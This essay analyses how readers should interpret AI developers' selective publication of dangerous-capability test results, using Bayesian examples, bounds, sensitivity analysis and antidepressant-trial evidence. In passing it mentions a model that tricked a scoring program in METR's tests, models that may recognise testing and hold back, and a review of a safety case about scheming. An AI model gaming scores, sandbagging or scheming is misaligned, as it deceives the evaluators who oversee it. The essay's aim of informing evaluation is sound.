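Of the 44 models without a published result, 20 are dangerous, so silence raises the probability of danger from 20% to 45%. Developers have a reason to hide dangerous results even from readers who do this calculation, because publishing them would raise the probability to 100%.

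The probability that a silent model is dangerous is higher than the probability that its developer is hiding a dangerous result. Of the 44 silent models, 14 (32%) have a hidden dangerous result, and six others are dangerous without their developers knowing.

If developers test 95% of models, only four safe models have no published result, and the probability that a model without one is dangerous is 20/24, or 83%. But developers may also withhold safe results, perhaps because they seem uninteresting. If developers test 70% of models and withhold half of the safe results, 52 safe models have no published result instead of 24, and the probability falls from 45% to 28%.

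| Share of models tested | Probability of danger given silence, if developers publish all safe results | The same, if they publish half of safe results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 70% | 45% | 28% |
| 95% | 83% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 33% |

The right-hand column rises slowly. If developers routinely leave half of their safe results unpublished, even a reader who is certain that the developer ran the test would put the probability of danger at only 33%.

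In all these cases, the dangerous models have no published result, whether or not their developers tested them. A developer that avoids testing a model it suspects is dangerous therefore looks the same to readers as one that tests it and hides the result. What silence tells the reader depends only on how many safe models have a published result. The more likely it is that a harmless model from the same developer would have one, the more worrying the silence is.

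Real tests make mistakes, unlike the perfect test in these examples. The test in the opening section caught 16 of 20 dangerous models and gave 8 false alarms among 80 safe ones. If developers run it on 70% of models and publish only negative results, the probability of danger given silence is about 37%, compared with 45% for a perfect test. The probability is lower because the silent group includes some safe models with false alarms, and excludes the dangerous models that the test missed, whose reassuring results were published.

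### Publishing only the good news

Developers usually have several results and can choose which to publish. Hyun Song Shin studied companies with an unknown number of good and bad results, and found that they publish the good ones and drop all the bad ones, which he called a sanitation strategy. Readers know that companies do this, so they pay attention to how many good results are missing.

Suppose a capability has three standard tests, and a developer has a 70% chance of running each one, whether the model is safe or dangerous. A safe model gets a reassuring result on 90% of its tests, and a dangerous one on 50%. The developer publishes only the reassuring results. The prior probability of danger is again 20%.

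| Reassuring results published | Probability of danger | Probability if the reader ignores the missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 of 3 | 12% | 7% |
| 1 of 3 | 30% | 12% |
| 0 of 3 | 58% | 20% |

A model with one reassuring result and two missing ones is more likely to be dangerous than a model the reader knows nothing about, because the missing results raise the estimated risk more than the reassuring one lowers it. A reader who ignored the missing tests would conclude that the model is less likely to be dangerous.

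These readers judge the risk correctly on average. Among many models with two published results, about 12% really would be dangerous. But they can only work this out because they know there are three tests and how often developers run them. Readers of real model reports rarely know either.

Companies also publish more bad news than Shin's theory predicts. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 produced hundreds of working Firefox exploits, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Companies have strategic reasons to publish some bad results, so these admissions don't show that the rest of a report is complete.

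Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of new hedge funds, which often trade with their own money before they accept outside investors. A fund manager later publishes part of this early trading record and can choose its start date to leave out early losses. But if every manager with a poor record published nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that managers with slightly poor records would do better to show theirs. In Jiang's analysis, some managers therefore leave in early losses they could have cut. A developer that tests many snapshots of a model and reports only on the later ones is in a similar position, so a few unflattering scores in its report don't prove that nothing is missing.

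### Dropping results to imitate a safer model

A developer with hundreds of runs can leave out some of the bad ones, which is subtler than publishing only the good ones. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) analyses a sender who has a large set of genuine data and can drop observations but can't invent them. The sender's best strategy is often to drop just enough bad observations to make the rest look like the complete data of someone with a better product.

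Suppose a safe model fails a hacking task in 80% of runs and a dangerous model fails it in 40%. Of every 100 models, 20 are dangerous. Half of all developers do 100 runs and half do 200, which is enough runs that luck matters little, so this example ignores it. A developer that runs a dangerous model 200 times gets 80 failures and 120 successes. If it publishes all 80 failures and only 20 of the successes, its record shows 100 runs with an 80% failure rate. An honest developer that ran a safe model 100 times would publish the same record.

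| Model and runs | Number of models | What the developer publishes | Probability of danger, according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 200 runs | 40 | All 200 runs | 0% |
| Safe, 100 runs | 40 | All 100 runs | 20% |
| Dangerous, 200 runs | 10 | 100 selected runs | 20% |
| Dangerous, 100 runs | 10 | 50 selected runs | 100% |

Readers see 50 records of 100 runs each, ten of them from dangerous models, so they give each model a 20% chance of being dangerous. This benefits a developer that ran a dangerous model 200 times and published only 100 of the runs. It hurts an honest developer that ran a safe model 100 times, because readers suspect it of dropping results. A developer that ran a dangerous model only 100 times can't make it look safe. The model failed 40 times, enough for a convincing record of at most 50 runs, and readers know that every developer does more than 50.

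The imitation works because readers don't know how many runs each developer did. If 90% of developers do 100 runs, only two dangerous models are mixed in with 72 safe ones, and the probability of danger for a record of 100 runs falls to about 3%. If readers know that a developer did 100 runs, they can take a complete record at face value. Gao proves that the distortion shrinks and finally vanishes as readers become more certain about how much data the sender has.

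Readers are more suspicious of a short record when they expect developers to have a lot of data. If 90% of developers do 200 runs, a record of 100 runs comes from a dangerous model 69% of the time. An honest developer with a small testing budget can therefore look worse than it deserves when most companies test heavily.

Gao also points out that nobody can detect this kind of omission from the published data alone, since the selected runs look like a natural sample. A reader needs some idea of how much data there should be. A plausible failure rate in a model report is therefore no evidence that the developer included every run.

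More detailed results make imitation harder. Suppose the developer has to say whether each failed run broke down early or late in the task. A safe model fails early in 60% of runs and late in 20%, while a dangerous one fails early in 10% and late in 30%. The overall failure rates are still 80% and 40%. To imitate 100 runs of a safe model, the developer now needs 60 early failures, which takes 600 runs of the dangerous model instead of 200. In Gao's analysis, recording results in finer categories never makes readers worse off and often helps them.

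### Tests announced in advance

Developers could try to avoid suspicion by announcing a test in advance and promising to publish the result, but they could still run other tests in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this situation, using drug companies as an example. A company registers the trials it needs for a drug's approval, but it may later run further trials and conceal or delay the results.

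Suppose an announced test leaves readers thinking that a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Half of all developers can then run a second, decisive test in private, and they publish the result only if the model is safe. If no second result appears, readers should raise their probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 67%. This is unfair to developers that couldn't run a second test, but readers can't distinguish them from developers that withheld a bad result.

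According to Dai and colleagues, a developer that can't prove it ran no private tests loses credibility only if readers don't know how many more tests it could have run. If they know the maximum, the developer can run that many and publish them all. The extra tests can even be uninformative, because their only purpose is to show that nothing is hidden. Private tests are also of little concern if the announced test already settles the reader's decision, because the developer then gains nothing by looking for a better result.

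*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a finding by Henry (2009) that someone who does research in private may do extra research to make up for readers' suspicion that they have published selectively. For AI models, this would mean some additional testing, although outsiders would not see all the results.

### Do readers see through silence?

All of these arguments assume that readers are suspicious of silence, but laboratory experiments suggest that many are not suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player held private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed good information and withheld bad information. Many of the others were too trusting when they were shown nothing, unless they received repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld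 information correctly predicted how the others would react, so they had good reason to expect that withholding it would work.

Even a few gullible readers can stop unravelling before every developer publishes. Suppose again that every developer has a safety score from 0 to 100 and can publish it for free. If half of the readers treat silence as an average score of 50 and the other half judge it correctly, developers with scores below 33 will stay silent, because silence gives them an average rating of 33. The cut-off is the same when every reader is rational but developers leave a quarter of models untested.

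Hearing both sides doesn't necessarily give a trusting reader a fair picture. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) analyse readers who simply average whatever they are shown. In one example, a fifth of all results have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. If one side shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and both get equal space, the reader's average is 6.5. If these values were danger ratings, a reader who gave equal weight to a critic's worst findings and a developer's best ones would overestimate the danger. Cao and Sun note that people in experiments are less suspicious than they should be but not completely trusting, so real readers probably do somewhat better than this.

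In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose among AI systems when they have incomplete information. The 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label that was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones.

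The labels helped people avoid bad systems. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer. The labels raised their earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions when three of the ten systems were bad, and by about 24 when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was only 8 coins and could have been due to chance. The labels had no clear effect on how often people used the AI systems overall.

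This was a serious mistake in the market with nine bad systems. There, a system with a high accuracy label had only a one in four chance of being good, so it would give the right answer about 34% of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Participants still handed over about a third of their decisions. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when few were bad and underestimated it when most were, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct this.

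The experiment is only indirect evidence about silence, because the researchers, not a seller, chose what to leave out. The participants were also members of the public playing for small sums, and a regulator with expert staff may do better. Still, the experiment suggests that people make good use of the information in front of them but don't think enough about what it leaves out. Jin and colleagues found the same mistake.

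Readers of model reports get less feedback than the participants in either study. Someone who trusts a developer that says nothing about a test will seldom find out what it left out, so they are unlikely to learn from experience to be more careful.

### How the assumptions fail for AI developers

Unravelling requires readers to know that a result exists, and whether they do varies a great deal between AI companies. Of the nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis reviewed, hardly any published safety results for most of their models. If about 4% of safe models come with a published result, silence raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. A reader should not conclude that these developers are hiding bad results, but 21% is not reassuring, since a published negative result lowered the probability to 5% in the opening section's example.

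Silence is much more informative if a developer has promised to run a test, or has reported it for all its earlier models. Suppose a developer would publish a safe result 95% of the time. If a new report then leaves the test out without explanation, the probability that the model is dangerous rises to 83%. So readers should be more suspicious of a missing result from a company that normally publishes a lot than from one that never publishes anything. The more open company can avoid this suspicion by explaining the omission, as Anthropic did when it dropped a cyber test that had become too easy.

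Readers also may not know which results a developer wants to show, since a high score on a hacking test can impress customers as well as alarm regulators. In the example of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 70% of each kind are tested. If developers publish all dangerous results because they are impressive and hide all safe ones because they look weak, 86 models have no published result, and only six of those are dangerous. Silence then lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 7%. If developers instead hide half of the results of each kind, the probability stays at 20%.

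With the same amount of testing, the probability that a model is dangerous when its developer is silent about a test could be anything from 7% to 45%, depending on the developer's motives. The higher end is more plausible for tests of abilities with little commercial value, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Developers have conflicting motives for publishing tests of hacking and programming skills, so silence about those is harder to interpret.

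Publishing test results takes AI developers staff time, and some results are too hazardous to print in full. More alarming results are often harder to publish, so an unpublished result can be a sign of danger even if the developer is acting responsibly.

A developer also can't easily prove a reassuring result. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling can break down when senders can only partly verify what they know. A developer can publish a low score, but it can't easily prove to outsiders that its testers did all they could to bring out the capability. A developer that tested thoroughly may therefore look no better than one that tested carelessly. This gives it less reason to publish, so silence is less alarming than it would be if good results were easy to prove.

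Readers can apply the same reasoning to missing details. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) examines senders whose private information is the age of an otherwise accurate measurement. If proving the age is burdensome, senders with fresh measurements still do it, while those with old ones stay silent. By analogy, if a company doesn't report which snapshot of a model it tested, readers have some reason to suspect an early one. That reason is weak if the company never reports the snapshot, and stronger if it usually does.

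When Grok 4 launched without published results from dangerous capability evaluations, Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, replied to critics that the company had run them. This ruled out one innocent explanation for the missing results, that the tests had not been run. In the table of 100 models, learning that a silent developer has tested its model raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 45% to 100% if developers always publish safe results, but only from 28% to 33% if they withhold half of them. xAI published its results six weeks later, so slow publication was at least part of the explanation. Readers in July could not have known this, but the smaller increase would still have been more sensible, because xAI had no settled habit of publishing safe results on time.

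## What can still be concluded when the selection rule is unknown?

Readers could correct for a developer's selection rule if they knew it, but they rarely do, and the developer's own account of the rule is only as reliable as the developer. Some conclusions still hold whatever the rule was. For others, readers can work out how much selection it would take to overturn them.

### Bounds that need no trust

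Survey researchers face a similar problem when people refuse to answer a question. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) starts by assuming only that the missing answers lie within the possible range.

Suppose a developer ran ten tests, each giving a success rate between 0% and 100%, and published six with a mean of 20%. The six rates add up to 120 percentage points. If the model scored 0% on the four unpublished tests, the mean over all ten is 120/10, or 12%. If it scored 100% on those four, the mean is (120 + 400)/10, or 52%. The mean over all ten therefore lies between 12% and 52%, however the developer chose which tests to publish.

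In general, if a developer publishes a share s of its results and their mean is m, the mean M of all its results satisfies

s × m ≤ M ≤ s × m + (1 − s).

The width of the range is 1 − s, the share of results that are missing. Running the six published tests a thousand more times would narrow a confidence interval, but this range narrows only when the developer publishes more of the missing results.

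The formula requires the total number of tests. If the developer ran 20 tests and published the same six, the mean lies between 6% and 76%. If it ran 100, the range is about 1% to 95%. A reader who has no idea how many tests the developer ran therefore gets no useful upper limit from the published results. The method also requires a maximum score. METR's time horizons have none, so a single unpublished result could in principle raise the average to any level.

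Taking 20% as the answer, as most people would, assumes that the missing results resemble the published ones. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Weaker assumptions give a range within the limits of 12% and 52%. If the reader is confident that the developer wanted to look safe, the four missing tests probably had a mean of at least 20%, and the range becomes 20% to 52%. If the developer wanted to look capable, it becomes 12% to 20%. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

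Incomplete records can also narrow the range when combined. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the patients all have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Two partial sets of results for the same model on the same tests could be combined in the same way. If their ranges did not overlap, the reader would know that the test settings or the model versions had differed.

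Real reports sometimes contain enough information to calculate bounds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Anthropic gave the model 328 test prompts and collected five answers to each, for a total of 1,640. It reported that the model did worse than a standard refusal on four prompts, but not how many of the answers were harmful. Kaur points out that the harm rate per answer, which matters more to users, cannot be calculated from these figures.

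The rate of harmful answers can be bounded, but the bounds depend on how Anthropic scored a prompt. If it counted a prompt when any of the five answers was harmful, the four counted prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers, and the rate is between 0.2% and 1.2%. If it counted a prompt only when most of the answers were harmful, the other 324 prompts could each have produced two harmful answers, and the upper bound rises to 41%. The true rate was very unlikely to be near 41%, but a sentence explaining the scoring would have ruled that out.

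### How selection weakens a verdict

Many evaluations produce a positive or negative result rather than an average. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models are dangerous. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. If every developer runs the test once and publishes the result, 4 dangerous and 76 safe models test negative, so a negative result lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 5%.

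Suppose that each developer may try up to three times and publishes the first negative result it gets. A dangerous model has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of testing positive all three times, so about 10 of the 20 dangerous models get a negative result to publish, as do practically all of the 80 safe ones. A model with a published negative therefore has about an 11% chance of being dangerous. With up to ten attempts, 18 of the 20 dangerous models get a negative, and that chance rises to 18%.

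A developer that wants its model to look capable can repeat a test and publish only a positive result. If each developer runs the test once and reports the result, a positive result raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 80%, because 16 dangerous models and 4 safe ones test positive. If developers can try ten times, all 20 dangerous models get a positive result, but so do about 32 safe ones, and the probability is only 38%.

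| Attempts allowed | Probability of danger after a published negative | Probability of danger after a published positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 8% | 71% |
| 3 | 11% | 63% |
| 5 | 14% | 52% |
| 10 | 18% | 38% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |

With 100 attempts, almost any model can produce either result, so the published result is uninformative and the probability that the model is dangerous returns to 20%. Selection of this kind never raises the probability above 20%, as long as developers of safe and dangerous models are equally ready to publish. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can therefore still conclude that a published negative leaves the probability between 5% and 20%.

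These figures assume that the attempts are independent, as with the hidden batches of runs discussed earlier. If a test misses a dangerous model because the prompts are poor, repeating it with the same prompts will probably give the same wrong answer. In the extreme case where all ten attempts always agree, they count as one, and a published negative result lowers the probability to 5% after all. Kaur similarly points out that in red teaming, an expert who sends a model a hundred requests, each building on the last, has made one attempt. A second attempt has to start from the beginning, for example with a different expert, and carry nothing over from the first.

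### What an honest negative is worth

Even a negative result that nobody selected may be weak evidence. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how much a reader should lower the probability that a model is dangerous if it gives no harmful answers to a set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%. A reader who started at 20% should then drop to about 2%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the reader should drop only to 16%, because even the dangerous model would probably have given no harmful answers.

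The number of prompts can determine whether a harmful answer raises or lowers the probability that a model is dangerous. If dangerous models give harmful answers to 1% of prompts and other models to 0.5%, a dangerous model would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected, so it lowers the probability of danger to about 4%. If the single harmful answer came from only ten prompts, it would raise the probability to 32%. When a developer publishes one harmful answer without the number of prompts, readers can't tell which case applies. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and prompts for a harm rate of this kind.

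Readers also need to know how often the test detects the capability when it is there. The 80% in the example above was invented. Kaur proposes that developers measure this rate with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If the testers fail to bring out the capability in that model, their failure with a new model means little. She writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a measured rate may overstate how often the test would detect the capability in a new model that recognises that it is being tested and holds back.

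*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what else a reader has to accept before treating a model's poor test results as evidence of safety. The developer must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, any model able to cause a harm must also be able to do the tasks that test for it, and the testers must have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that regulators should halt development if a company can't justify these assumptions. Even readers who reject that policy can accept that, without the assumptions, a poor result supports conclusions only about the specific tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

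*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that its models were unable to scheme, or secretly work against their developers. The reviewers graded how strongly the models' poor test results supported each claim. They rated the evidence on stealth as moderate support for a narrow claim, but weak support for the stronger claim that a model lacked the stealth of a top human expert in real use.

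### When a positive result holds up

A positive result is still strong evidence after selection if a model without the capability could hardly have produced it. In the table above, the probability of danger after a positive result fell from 80% to 38% when the result was picked from ten attempts, because the test gave false alarms for 5% of safe models. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the probability would still be 72%, and with a rate of 0.1%, it would be 96%.

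Demonstrated feats have a false alarm rate close to zero, because a model is very unlikely to perform one by luck. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, the model had to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Even if Anthropic had hidden 10,000 failed attempts, the published successes would still prove that Mythos 5.1 can build an exploit that does this. They would not show how often it succeeds, because that depends on the number of failures.

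A feat shows what a model can do only if readers know that the model performed it. The TaskRabbit story looked like a feat until the transcripts showed how much the testers had supplied. A model may also have found the answers online or tricked the scoring program, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Kaur's standard, a harmful output that the testers can reproduce, rules out some of these errors but not a scoring fault that recurs every time.

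A positive result is also stronger evidence of danger if the developer would have preferred to hide it. Suppose a developer wants its model to look safe, tries up to three times for a negative result, and publishes a positive one only if all three attempts come out positive. About 10 of the 20 dangerous models would test positive all three times, but only about 0.01 of the 80 safe ones would. A model with a published positive therefore has a more than 99% probability of being dangerous, compared with 80% after a positive from a single test whose result is published either way.

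This argument depends on knowing what the developer wants. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability obliged the company to restrict the model, but security firms also learned from it that the model was very good at their work. The pathogen scores that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 are a clearer case of results published against the developer's interest. Few customers pay for help with acquiring a pathogen, and the lower score passed Anthropic's mark so narrowly that a few extra runs might have brought it below. But Anthropic already applied the stronger safeguards to earlier models, so publishing the score had less effect on it than it would have had on a company near the threshold for the first time.

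A positive result is weakest as evidence when a model without the capability would have a fair chance of producing it and the developer benefits from publishing it. Results that such a model could produce include a score slightly above the average for human experts, a high rating from one of several experts, or a vivid anecdote. If a company that sells hacking software reports that its model outscored professionals on one set of challenges, the reader should ask how many other sets it tried. The same result from a company trying to avoid a safety threshold would deserve more weight.

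### How strong would the selection have to be?

Readers can also calculate how much selection would overturn their conclusion, and then judge whether that much is plausible. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it doesn't require estimating how much the developer selected.

Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, developed a method for medicine and psychology, where studies that find a clear effect ("affirmative" studies) are more likely to be published. If affirmative studies are five times as likely to be published as the rest, each published non-affirmative study represents five times as many studies as a published affirmative one, so the correction gives it five times the weight. The analyst raises this ratio until the overall conclusion no longer holds.

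In the earlier example, a developer published all 80 of its negative results but only 5 of its 20 positive ones. A reader sees 85 results, of which 5, or 6%, are positive. If the developer was twice as likely to publish a negative result as a positive one, each published positive counts twice, and the share is 10 out of 90, or 11%. At a ratio of 4, which was the true one, it is 20%. At 16, it is 50%. So the conclusion that most of the results were negative holds for any ratio below 16, while the conclusion that fewer than a fifth were positive holds only below 4.

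To judge which ratios are plausible, Mathur and VanderWeele estimated them for 58 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). Affirmative results were on average 1.17 times as likely to be published as others, and the ratio was below about 3.5 in 95% of cases. By this standard, a ratio of 4 would be unusual and a ratio of 16 extraordinary. But these estimates come from research by many independent teams, whereas an AI developer controls everything it publishes about its own tests and could leave out every unwelcome result. They are therefore a poor guide to how extreme a developer's selection might be.

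The same reasoning applies to a single verdict. Suppose a reader will use a model if the probability of danger is below 10%. One honest negative result gives 5%, but the table of attempts shows that the probability passes 10% if the developer was ready to try three times, and reaches 18% with ten attempts. After a positive result, a reader who concludes that the model is more likely dangerous than not is right with up to five attempts, but not with six.

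Whether a developer could plausibly have made three or ten attempts depends mostly on how much time and money each one takes. If a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, the developer of such a model needs an average of five attempts to get a negative result. It could run a multiple-choice test five times in an afternoon, and may already have done so for ordinary reasons such as checking the software. Five uplift trials, each with many volunteers and months of work, would be expensive and hard to keep secret. Selection among attempts is therefore a serious objection to a single negative score on an automated test, but a much weaker one to a negative uplift trial.

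Some conclusions hold however strong the selection is. Mathur and VanderWeele calculate a worst case by discarding all the affirmative studies and averaging only the rest. For 75 studies of violent video games and aggressive behaviour, this reduced the correlation from 0.15 to 0.08. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) applied the worst case to 13 meta-analyses in psychology, and some effect remained in 12 of them.

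Other conclusions are more fragile than they look. A meta-analysis of a class of cancer drugs had reported no significant publication bias. Mathur and VanderWeele found that if favourable results were only twice as likely to be published, the evidence would no longer rule out that the drugs had no effect on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse.

The method gives unwelcome results more weight, so it needs at least some of them. In a meta-analysis of optimism and diet, only two of the 15 studies were not affirmative, and the worst-case estimate was so uncertain that it was almost useless. The method can't be applied to a model report that contains only reassuring results. The reader can then only ask how many attempts would overturn the conclusion, or use the bounds.

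### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are valid but useless. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose something similar for surveys in the 1950s, later abandoned the idea because the values were too large. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, so they cannot show whether it helps or harms. A range of 12% to 52% may seem no better to someone deciding whether a model is safe.

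Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at a mean success rate of 60%, the range of 12% to 52% is narrow enough to show that they aren't required, because no possible set of missing results could raise the mean to 60%. If the threshold were 10%, the same range would show that they are required. The question stays open only for thresholds between 12% and 52%, and in those cases reporting a single figure of 20% would have hidden the uncertainty.

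Manski also shows how to decide when doubt remains. One method, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $30 million, and without them each percentage point of the model's true mean success rate causes $1 million of expected harm. If the true mean is 12%, buying the safeguards wastes $18 million. If it is 52%, not buying them causes $22 million more harm than they would have cost, so the rule favours buying. A reader who took the published 20% as the truth would refuse, and one who prepared only for the worst outcome would pay up to $52 million. The choice between these rules is a matter of values, but a reader can use the range to work out how much each option could lose.

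The bounds are most useful for showing which missing fact matters most. Each row below starts from the same six published tests with a mean of 20%.

| What else the reader knows | Range for the mean of all tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the number of tests | Just above 0% to just below 100% |
| The developer ran at most 20 tests | 6% to 76% |
| It ran ten tests | 12% to 52% |
| It ran ten, and the missing ones had a mean of at least 20% | 20% to 52% |
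| It ran ten, and none of the missing ones was above 40% | 12% to 28% |
| It ran ten and published two more, also with a mean of 20% | 16% to 36% |

A reader should first ask the developer how many tests it ran. That number helps more than any other single fact, and the developer can disclose it without revealing anything hazardous. The reader should then ask for the highest unpublished score, because an upper limit on the missing scores helps more than two further results. Manski, in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, similarly argues that better data can ease the choice between strong conclusions and credible ones.

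The developer's answer also has to be true, which can be hard to check. As Gao notes, verifying that data are real is easier than verifying that they are complete. An outsider can check a published exploit by running it, but needs access to the company's records to check its claim to have run only ten tests.

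## Can the corrections used in medical research be applied to AI tests?

Medical researchers have tried to correct for unpublished studies since the 1970s. For antidepressants, they later obtained the complete record from a drug regulator and could check how well the corrections worked. The corrections worked best when there were dozens of similar studies, which a single model report doesn't contain. They are more promising for a benchmark that developers have reported for many models.

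### Weighting by publication rate

The simplest correction divides the number of published positive results by the share of positive results that the developer publishes, and does the same for negative results. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests and 30 are positive. If it publishes 20% of the positive results and 80% of the negative ones, readers see 6 positives and 56 negatives, so only about 10% of the published results are positive.

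A reader who knows the two publication rates can undo the selection by dividing each published count by its rate. The 6 positives represent 6/0.2 = 30 tests and the 56 negatives represent 56/0.8 = 70, which gives the true figure of 30 positives in 100 tests. Mathur and VanderWeele's sensitivity analysis uses the same kind of weighting with many possible ratios between the two rates, whereas a correction relies on one ratio being right.

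The result depends on those rates. The table shows what a reader would conclude from the same 62 results, assuming in each case that the developer published 80% of its negative results.

| Assumed publication rate for positives | Estimated number of positives | Estimated share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5 | 10% |
| 40% | 15 | 18% |
| 20% | 30 | 30% |
| 10% | 60 | 46% |
| 5% | 120 | 63% |

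We can't tell from the 62 results which row is right. Even if the rates are correct, chance adds error. A developer that publishes each positive with 20% probability could easily publish 4 or 8 instead of 6, which would change the estimate to 22% or 36%. If there were only 5 positives in total, there would be a 33% chance that it published none, and the correction would then estimate that there were no positives, because zero divided by 0.2 is zero.

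### The antidepressant trials

Publication rates for antidepressant trials are known because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. The companies describe their methods in advance and later submit the results, including the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs with the articles in medical journals. A positive result in a drug trial means that the drug worked, so the company wants to publish it.

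| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. The journals also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

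These figures allow a test of the simple correction. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials (97%) and, in some form, 14 of the other 36 (39%). Dividing the 48 apparent positives by the first rate and the 3 apparent negatives by the second gives a positive share of 86%, still far above the FDA's 51%. The correction makes up for missing trials, but not for the 11 that journals presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgment. If those articles had agreed with the FDA, the correction would have recovered the 51% exactly.

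Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals reported seven of the other 15 accurately and never published six. The remaining two appeared only in a joint analysis that made them look positive. By the update's count, which differs slightly from the original one, the share of non-positive trials reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%.

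The authors think new rules probably played a major part, since journals began to require registration in 2005 and a US law made it compulsory in 2007. But they add that publicity and lawsuits might have caused much of the change anyway. The newer group is also small and covers a single type of drug.

Because of this improvement, publication rates from older trials can give wrong estimates for newer ones. Journals published 9 of the 15 newer non-positive trials in some form, or 60%, compared with 39% of the older ones. Even if every article had been accurate, a reader who applied the old rates to the newer trials would have estimated that 40% were positive, when the true share was 50%.

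### Corrections without a register

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so statisticians have developed several methods of finding signs of selection in the published results. Each method depends on an assumption about the unpublished results.

The oldest correction is the file-drawer number, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979 in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. It is the number of unpublished studies with no effect on average that would be needed to cancel out a published finding. Rosenthal described an extreme case in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while researchers' file drawers hold the 95% that found nothing.

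The calculation starts from each study's z-score, which is the distance of its result from "no effect", measured in standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error that chance causes). Adding up the z-scores of k studies and dividing by √k gives a combined score, which is statistically significant if it is above 1.645. Hidden studies with an average z-score of 0 leave the sum unchanged and only increase the number of studies. The number of hidden studies needed to bring the combined score down to 1.645 is therefore

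X = (sum of z-scores)² / 2.706 − k,

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared.

Rosenthal's file-drawer method can make a chance finding look safe because it wrongly assumes that the unpublished studies have an average z-score of exactly zero. Suppose 200 teams study an effect that does not exist and publish only the significant results. By chance, about ten studies would be published, with an average z-score of about 2.06. Their file-drawer number is 20.6² / 2.706 − 10, or about 147. Rosenthal's rule of thumb treats a finding as safe if this number is above 5k + 10, where k is the number of published studies, so the threshold here is only 60. The 190 unpublished studies would actually average slightly below zero, because the highest scores had been published.

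A funnel plot graphs each study's estimated effect against its standard error. Large studies have small standard errors and cluster near the true effect at the top. Small studies scatter widely on both sides further down, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If researchers publish only significant results, small studies with modest effects are missing and the plot becomes lopsided. A study with a standard error of 0.10 needs an effect of about 0.20 to be significant, while one with a standard error of 0.25 needs about 0.49.

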